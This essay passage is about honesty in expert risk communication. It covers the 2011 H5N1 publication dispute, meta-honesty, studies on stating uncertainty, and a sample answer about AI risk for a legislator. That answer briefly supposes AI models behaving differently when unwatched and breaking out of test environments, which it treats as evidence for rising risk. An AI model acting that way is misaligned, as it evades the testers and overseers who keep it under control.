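In 2011 two teams of scientists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The teams wanted to publish their work in *Science* and *Nature*.

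That December a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials who needed those details, for example to look for the same mutations in wild birds, would get them privately. In Bostrom's terms, the board was trying to contain a data hazard after the idea was already public, since Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September.

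This silence deceived nobody, because the board said what kind of information it wanted to withhold and why. Other scientists could argue with it, and many did. But nobody set up a workable system for deciding who would see the full papers. In February 2012, participants in a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing them in full after a delay. The board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its mind, voting unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

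The dispute also shows that withholding a dangerous method can leave an exaggeration uncorrected. Fouchier had called his virus probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. Many people assumed that it killed ferrets as it spread through the air, but none of the ferrets that caught it that way died. Fouchier explained this publicly in February, but outsiders still couldn't read his paper to check. An AI company that withholds a dangerous test result should publish whatever it safely can about how severe the danger is, including anything reassuring.

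### Being honest about when you would lie

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed another way to handle secrets in *Meta-Honesty* (2018). He was dissatisfied with the rule of never saying anything false, because following it takes quick wits and tolerant company. Someone who keeps to it can't always answer "Fine" when asked how she is. He also thought always saying "I can neither confirm nor deny" was impractical, since a person would have to say it whenever she might have had something to hide.

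Under meta-honesty, you may lie where an unusually honest person would, but you must tell the truth about when you would lie. People should ask about this only hypothetically. A friend may ask whether you would ever hide someone from a murderer, but not whether you are hiding someone now. Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty*, gives the example of a person who admits that he might lie to free a friend unjustly imprisoned by a corrupt government. Pace also quotes Yudkowsky's test for whether to tell a lie, which is whether you would publicly defend the view that unusually honest people should lie in a hypothetical case like yours.

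Meta-honesty does little to help a public speaker win trust. If the legislator asks the researcher whether she would ever overstate a risk, he learns little from a "no", because a liar would say the same. Old friends can judge whether such an answer is sincere, but a television audience can't. A newspaper might also report her honest remark about murderers as "AI expert admits she would lie".

Yudkowsky's test is more useful to her before she speaks. She would struggle to persuade voters that honest experts should give legislators false numbers, which is a good reason not to give them any. She could also publish a narrow promise: "I won't explain how to make a weapon, and I'll tell you when I'm holding something back for that reason. I won't change an estimate to win a vote." If her emails later revealed a different estimate from the one she gave publicly, people could hold her to that promise.

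### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

An alarmed speaker may leave out her doubts because she fears nobody will trust an expert who sounds unsure. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Participants read short texts about topics such as unemployment, tigers in India and global warming. Some saw only one figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

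The table gives the combined results as effect sizes. An effect size of 1 would mean that the group's average differed by one standard deviation from the average of people who saw no uncertainty. The standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary.

| Compared with a single figure | Figure with a range | Figure with a sentence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
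| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (could easily be zero) | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.15 is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw no range would trust the number more about 54% of the time. The same comparison for the sentence about uncertainty would give about 65%.

Van der Bles and her co-authors then ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw the rate given as 3.9%, with a range "between 3.7% and 4.1%", noticed the uncertainty but showed no significant loss of trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. One of the online experiments was about immigration, and people's prior views on it didn't change how they reacted to uncertainty.

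Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same in a follow-up during the pandemic, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the source. A vague sentence about uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. In a British study of 2,309 people, half read a current figure for COVID-19 deaths and half read a forecast, and adding a range did no detectable harm to trust in either. Several researchers worked on both this paper and the earlier one, so the follow-up is not a fully independent check.

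These results favour giving numbers over saying "nobody really knows". They also favour giving a best estimate with the range, because in one experiment a range on its own lowered trust in the number, while the same range next to a best estimate didn't. But in Kerr's studies, admitting uncertainty never increased trust. A small average effect can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports that in some studies 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

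AI risk is a harder case than any of these. Official statisticians calculate their ranges from data, and the ranges shown in these experiments were far narrower than the spread of experts' estimates of AI risk.

### When the audience misunderstands science

Some people may trust experts less after an honest explanation because they misunderstand how experts work. Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), concludes from this that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, open or honest with the public.

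Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, sets out John's reasoning. People who can't check a scientific claim accept it on two assumptions: that scientific institutions assert only what meets their own standards, and that whatever meets those standards should be believed. But many people picture science as more certain and orderly than it is. When they see scientists guessing, quarrelling or clinging to a theory, they conclude that the institution has failed, even if it is working normally. John thinks this happened when people read the stolen climate emails. Companies that profit from doubt can exploit such misunderstandings, as the tobacco industry did.

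John would therefore allow scientists to say some things that aren't strictly true if this leads people to a well-supported belief. He calls this "well-leading", as opposed to misleading. In his example, a shepherd sees one wolf attacking his sheep and shouts that there is a pack. The villagers come running because they now believe, correctly, that the sheep are in danger.

John wouldn't accept a comparison between the researcher who says "fifty per cent" and the shepherd, because he forbids "wishful speaking", which Figdor explains as passing on claims that aren't well established to achieve some other goal. The shepherd can see his wolf, but the researcher has no well-established estimate of AI risk to lead the legislator towards.

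If John is right, experts on AI gain some smaller freedoms, none of which requires saying anything false. A spokeswoman for an expert panel may announce its estimate even if she privately thinks it too low, and she deceives nobody if she makes clear that the estimate is the panel's. A scientist may keep a frightening result to herself until colleagues have checked it. And an expert who says "this is partly guesswork" should explain why she still gives a number, since some listeners will take guesswork as a sign of incompetence.

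Well-leading itself is much harder to defend. Figdor objects that it uses people's beliefs as mere means, which is John's own complaint about wishful speaking. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, points out that it fails if the speaker admits to it, and that it works only on people who already trust her. It reminded him of a 1961 survey in which about 90% of doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Some feared patients would kill themselves, though they had no good evidence for this.

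Moore also thinks John overlooks that most people judge experts by relying on someone else who has looked closely. Legislators held an inquiry into the climate emails, and the campaign group ACT UP learned enough about AIDS research to challenge the way scientists ran their trials. A speaker who is short of time can therefore give the public a short version and give reporters, legislators' staff and critics a longer one with her reasons and doubts. The longer version should add detail without changing the answer.

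### An answer for the legislator

Suppose the bill would make companies test their most powerful models before release, and the legislator asks the researcher for her number. She could say:

> "I think there's about a 10% chance that AI kills most people or permanently takes control from us, but that's my judgement, not a measurement. Other researchers' estimates run from well under 1% to over 90%. I'd lower mine if outside testers could show that the most powerful models stay under control even when nothing indicates that they're being watched, and I'd raise it if more of them broke out of their test environments. I'd want this bill even if the chance were 1%, because testing these models costs very little compared with what we could lose."

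She should include the last sentence only if she believes it, but the arithmetic is good reason to believe it. Suppose the bill costs $10 billion and cuts the risk by a tenth, whatever the risk is. If the risk is 1%, the bill lowers it by a tenth of a percentage point, which saves an expected eight million of the eight billion people alive, at $1,250 each. If the risk is 10%, it saves ten times as many. The bill is a bargain in both cases if it works, so the legislator would do better to ask her whether it would work than to wait for a higher risk estimate.

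This answer takes about forty seconds to say. A campaigner can call the risk "a coin toss" in a few seconds, and a news programme is more likely to use his clip. An editor could also cut her answer down to "not a measurement", and the legislator may take the spread of estimates as proof that nobody knows anything. The BBC experiment does little to ease these concerns, because it measured whether people who had already opened an article trusted it, not whether a more cautious headline would have led them to open it. As the Danish and American vaccine experiments showed, people can also trust a frank speaker more and still not do what she wants.

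If she has only five seconds, she can say, "About one in ten, and I'd act on much less." This leaves out what her colleagues think, but it doesn't deceive the legislator unless she wants him to believe they agree with her. If he replies, "So the experts say ten per cent," she has to correct him.

He may still drop the bill. But she has told him what would change her estimate, so if more models escape from their tests and she raises the estimate, he will have less reason to suspect that she did so to win his vote.
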